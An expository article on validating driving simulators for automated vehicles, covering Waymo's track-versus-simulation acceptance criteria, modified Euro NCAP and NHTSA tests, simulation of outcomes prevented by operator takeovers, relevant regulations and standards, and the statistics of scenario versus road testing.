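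To remove error from the dummy's timing, the researchers measured when it had moved in four track runs and simulated each run again five times with the measured timing. They compared the car's paths using a distance that combines metres and seconds. Averaged over the whole path, the real drives differed from the new simulations by 0.9 to 1.4, while the simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. At the worst moment, the real and simulated drives differed by 5 to 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

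The researchers also replayed the recordings to find the causes of the six unsafe track runs. They attribute four to planning, with the software switching between giving way and going first, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. In the run that ended in a collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simulator that passes exact object positions to the policy could not have reproduced that detection failure, even if it had reported a crash in the same case for another reason. A comparison of outcomes should therefore include the cause of each failure.

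Track tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs.

### How Waymo uses its test track

Waymo scores its more than 13,000 collision-avoidance scenarios in simulation, but much of the sensor data comes from a test track. According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo usually stages an encounter on the track, records it with an instrumented vehicle and runs new software on the recording. Test drivers keep a safe distance from each other, and engineers can later change the positions or speeds of the other road users to make the encounter more dangerous. The result is an edited log of a track drive. For encounters that are too fast or need something the track lacks, such as a light-rail train, Waymo simulates the sensor data as well.

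Simulation does not run in real time, so the software's response time has to be modelled. Waymo makes each software module take as long as it does in the slowest 5% of cases on the road. This is pessimistic for a chain of modules, because three in a row would all be that slow only once in 8,000 times if their delays were independent. However, it does not cover the rare occasions when a module takes much longer.

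Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the software that it intends to release. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the software stays in control even if the car hits something. This is practical only with soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies. Waymo accepts the simulator if two conditions hold:

1. There are at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track.
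2. In most of the scenarios, the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment.

Both conditions are meant to make the simulator pessimistic, and Kusano and colleagues report that it is. But the first condition compares totals, so a false collision in one scenario could offset a real one that the simulator missed in another. The second allows the simulated vehicle to lag behind the real one in almost half of the scenarios. Being ahead is also not always pessimistic, because although it makes a collision with a stationary object more likely, it may let the vehicle get past a crossing pedestrian before the two can meet. Waymo has published the conditions but no scenario-by-scenario comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of this matters in practice.

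The number of track runs also limits the conclusions. Even if Waymo had drawn the 70 scenarios at random and the simulated and track results had agreed in every one, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 4.2%, by the formula for a run of passes. A policy that passes 300 independent simulated tests has a simulated failure rate of at most 1%, but its failure rate on the track could be about 5%, because it might fail there in some scenarios it passes in simulation. Thousands more simulated tests would not bring that figure below 4.2%; that would take more physical tests or good independent reasons to trust the simulator.

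The soft targets Kusano and colleagues describe are pedestrians and cyclists, so it is unclear how well the comparison covers stalled cars and cut-ins. They also note that dummy vehicles have limited speed and cannot move sideways quickly.

### When the hazard never arises

*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) reports how Waymo's vehicle performed in existing track tests for driver-assistance systems. The researchers chose some of the hardest tests from Euro NCAP and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including cut-ins, a cut-out that reveals a stopped car, and children and cyclists who emerge from behind parked cars.

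Many of the intended emergencies never took place because the Waymo vehicle detected the hazards and slowed down early. Its sensors detected the child before the parked cars hid it, and detected the cyclist between, over and under those cars. In the cut-out test, they detected the stopped car over the roof of the vehicle in front. The Waymo vehicle also slowed for the parked cars and for a nearby junction, so it fell below the speed the test required.

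The researchers had to change the tests to create the emergencies. They added parked vehicles, blocked the gaps underneath them, and used a taller lead vehicle in the cut-out test. They also removed a junction and a stop sign from the vehicle's map and covered the real signs on the track. For cut-ins, they reduced the distance from 10.7 and 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3 metres, and the other car braked at up to 0.5 g after changing lanes.

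The vehicle touched nothing in the original or altered tests. The shorter cut-ins were more informative. With both cars at 40 km/h, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 6.0 metres to avoid hitting a car that brakes at 0.5 g, so that driver would pass the original tests but fail at 3 metres.

Schnelle and colleagues conclude that such tests suit driver-assistance systems but cannot be applied to driverless cars without changes. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion because it would rather regulators and the public relied on its own methods. The practical finding is still convincing because the researchers describe the specific changes each test needed. They also warn that passing an unmodified test could create false confidence.

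A scripted hazard, or one added to a recorded drive, can fail to test the response it was meant to test. If the policy slows from 50 to 30 km/h before a hidden cyclist appears, the distance it needs to stop falls from 26.5 to 12.0 metres, which makes a hard test easy. Slowing early is good driving, but the run is not evidence that the policy can brake in an emergency. An evaluator can distinguish early caution from emergency braking by recording the speed and the gap when the hazard becomes visible. Running the policy on the same drive without the added hazard then shows whether it slowed because of something in the street or because it always drives slowly there.

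Removing the stop sign and the junction from the map restores the emergency, but the test then shows how the vehicle behaves when its map describes a simpler road than the one it is driving on. Schnelle and colleagues point out that a company could influence its results through the map it supplies.

### Simulating what a takeover prevented

During road tests, a trained operator can take control when a situation looks dangerous. This protects people, but it also hides how the software would have coped. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used simulation to fill in the missing outcomes for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019. The method works as follows:

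1. Start the simulation from the vehicle's exact position and motion just before the takeover, with the same version of the software.
2. Let the software drive on for a few seconds using the recorded sensor data.
3. Check whether the vehicle's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
4. If it does, replace that road user's recorded motion with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision, and check again.

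More than 99.9% of takeovers involved no contact. The researchers counted 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones, including one during 65,000 miles driven without an operator. They judged that none would have caused severe injuries.

The fourth step can only remove a predicted contact. If another car's recorded path stays clear of the simulated vehicle, the method keeps that path, though in the altered situation the driver might have swerved into the vehicle's way. The human model also gives only one response to each situation, while real drivers differ in how quickly they react. In one case, a car was driving towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road, and the researchers assumed its driver would not react because they thought the driver was drunk or exhausted. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers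 without a simulated contact might have ended in contact.

No experiment can check any of these outcomes, because the operator did take over. Researchers could still check the method by starting the same kind of simulation at moments when nobody took over and comparing it with what the vehicle and the surrounding traffic then did. That comparison would test the models thoroughly in ordinary traffic, but much less so in emergencies. Researchers could also restage some of the takeovers on a track with soft targets.

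Miles driven without an operator can be used to check the combined rate of actual and simulated contacts. In 2019 that rate was about 7.5 per million miles. At that rate, half a contact would be expected in 65,000 driverless miles, and one occurred. This is consistent with the prediction, but the sample is so small that the true driverless rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of the predicted rate to 11 times it.

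### Could an edited log have revealed these contacts?

Researchers can use the contacts that Schwall and colleagues describe to ask which real events a test with an injected hazard would have revealed. The contacts date from 2019 and 2020, so they do not show how Waymo's software drives today.

The Waymo vehicle ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in simulation. A driver swerved in front of it and braked hard although the road ahead was clear, apparently to provoke it. The Waymo vehicle braked fully and hit the other car at a relative speed of 1 mph. An edited log could have revealed this collision only if the added car both changed lanes and braked. The Waymo vehicle would probably have passed a test in which the car cut in at constant speed. The result is very sensitive to small errors. If the Waymo vehicle was slowing 1 m/s² faster than the other car, ten more centimetres of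 space would have prevented the contact.

In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind, usually while it was stopped or slowing for traffic or a signal. These included the one contact without an operator, in which the other car's airbags deployed. Injected hazards are a poor way to study these collisions because the result depends heavily on the traffic model. Waymo's collision count for its scenario tests leaves out impacts to the rear of its vehicle and any that happen while it is stationary, because its software and the reference driver would have the same result in those cases. But a policy can make such crashes more likely. In one simulated contact, the Waymo vehicle slowed almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn, and the car behind hit it at about 16 mph. Evaluators could find that fault with an edited log if they gave the following driver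 a realistic reaction time and recorded how hard the policy forced others to brake.

In four simulated contacts, the Waymo vehicle was slowing to turn right with its indicator on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. A test set with only stalled, slow, braking and cut-in vehicles would miss this case because the danger comes from behind. Once evaluators knew that drivers do this, they could easily add such a car to a log.

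### What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence, but they expect a developer to show that the simulator is good enough to support the claim. UN Regulation No. 157 lets a manufacturer use simulation to verify its safety concept, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage. The manufacturer must show that the tool is valid for those scenarios and that its results correlate with physical tests. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require evidence that the simulation is credible. Kusano and colleagues cite draft UN guidelines from the same year that suggest scenario tests as one part of certification. The broader UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force.

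The United States has long relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles and does not require federal approval of driving software before it goes on the road. Waymo, for example, set its own acceptance criterion. Schnelle and colleagues quote a 2020 presentation in which NHTSA acknowledged that track tests with several vehicles are burdensome and said it must determine what role simulation should have in its research.

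International standards describe the argument a developer should make. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but still behave dangerously, such as a policy that drives into a stalled car. Under ISO 34502, which covers scenario-based evaluation, a system can be judged against a limit on how often dangerous behaviour may occur, for example less than once in a stated number of hours, or against a competent and careful human driver. An edited log suits the comparison with a human driver, because that comparison does not require knowing how often the hazard occurs.

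The American standard UL 4600 is built around the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case, 300 passes with a stalled car could support the claim that the policy responds to stalled cars within a given range of speeds and distances. The developer would also need evidence that the simulated brakes and delays match those of the real vehicle, and that the sensors detect a stalled car at those distances.

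### Scenario tests and road miles

One argument that scenario tests are indispensable is that road driving provides little evidence about severe crashes. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles are enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor contacts but not to estimate the rate of serious ones. With no severe crash in that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one every two million miles. Road evidence also goes out of date quickly. Waymo had already changed its software by the time it published the 2019 results, and a new version can fail where the old one did not. A developer can run a scenario library on the new version before it carries any passengers.

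The case for road testing is that only driving on the road measures the crash rate directly. The accuracy of an estimate from scenario tests depends on the list of hazards, their assumed frequencies and the simulator. On the road, hazards occur at their true frequencies, and the other drivers and the car's brakes are real.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compared scenario-based testing with road testing using simple statistical models and found that neither is always better. Two invented examples show why. Suppose a policy hits one stalled car in ten, and a vehicle meets a stalled car once per million miles. Road testing would take about ten million miles, on average, to produce one such crash, while 30 independent simulated encounters would have a 96% chance of revealing the fault. Now suppose the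 policy also fails in half of its encounters with a hazard that nobody thought to include in the scenarios, and that this hazard occurs five times per million miles. Scenario tests would never reveal this fault, however many the developer ran, but a million miles of road testing would have a 92% chance of doing so.
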